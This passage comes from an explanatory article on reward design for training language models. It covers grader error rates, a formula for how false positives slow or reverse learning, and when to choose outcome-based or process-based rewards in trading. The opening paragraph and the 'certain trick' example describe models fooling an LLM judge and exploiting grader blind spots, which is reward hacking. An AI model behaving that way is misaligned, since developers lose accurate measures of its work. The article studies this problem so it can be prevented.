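A model can also learn to fool the judge. The judge tests whether a report agrees with the news, but it can't establish whether that kind of news predicts returns. A model could therefore score well by quoting accurately and arguing neatly for almost any share, or by exploiting a known bias of LLM judges. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed point and leave open whether a model trained for longer would find ways around the checks.

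### How many mistakes a grader can make

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a grader's mistakes merely slow training and when they reverse it. Suppose the grader passes a share TPR (true positive rate) of correct answers and a share FPR (false positive rate) of incorrect ones. The direction of learning depends only on the difference, J = TPR − FPR. In their simplified model of training, the probability p of an incorrect answer changes at the rate

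dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the grades. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the grades are. If J is zero, training has no direction. If J is negative, incorrect answers spread until they take over.

A grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones has a J (the difference between those rates) of 0.5. When half of the answers are incorrect, the model learns about half as fast as it would with a perfect grader. The slowdown grows as training continues. With a perfect grader, ten times as much training eventually cuts the error rate a hundredfold, but if the grader fails some correct answers, it cuts the error rate only tenfold.

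Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding errors to the grades given to a small model that was learning to write Python programs. The model got better at new problems when J was positive and worse when J was negative.

This result is reassuring only if the grader is equally likely to pass any incorrect answer. Suppose it passes 95% of correct programs and at first only 10% of incorrect ones, but always passes incorrect programs that use a certain trick. Programs that use the trick receive an average reward of 1, compared with 0.95 for correct programs, so training favours the trick. As it spreads, the false positive rate climbs towards 100% and J turns negative. A developer who measured the grader's accuracy only at the start of training would miss this change.

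### Choosing between outcomes and process

An outcome is a noisy grade of a decision, so a developer can use J to compare rewards based on outcomes with rewards based on a judge's grades. In the earlier example of company managers, strong plans worked 80% of the time and weak ones 40%, so outcomes have a J of 0.4. A judge that approved 90% of strong plans and 20% of weak ones would have a J of 0.7. The developer would need about five times as many outcomes as grades from this judge to measure the difference between strong and weak plans with the same relative precision.

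But J does not capture whether the model can learn to exploit each kind of mistake. When a judge approves a weak plan, something in the text probably persuaded it, and the model can learn to write more text like that, whereas it can't learn to reproduce the luck that lets a weak plan succeed. The judge's advantage may therefore shrink as training continues.

Outcome-based reward is preferable when a model makes many similar decisions, results arrive soon and mostly independently, and the score measures what the developer wants. Forecasting thousands of separate events meets these conditions, provided training counts the misses and doesn't rescale them in a way that favours exaggerated forecasts.

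Process-based reward is better when outcomes are few, slow or mostly due to one shared event, or when the worst result is too rare to show up in training. For example, if a model is rewarded for profits from selling insurance against market crashes, its training might never include a crash. Process-based reward also requires a reliable grader. It is much easier to build one that checks whether an agent confirmed a customer's eligibility before issuing a refund than one that judges a stock pick.

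In trading, neither process rewards nor outcome rewards are dependable alone, so a developer can reward the process and hold back some outcomes to test the grader. If trades with high reasoning scores do no better than those with low scores, the grader is probably rewarding reasoning that only looks good. This test also needs a lot of data. If highly rated trades beat the market 60% of the time and poorly rated ones 55%, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 800 independent trades of each kind.
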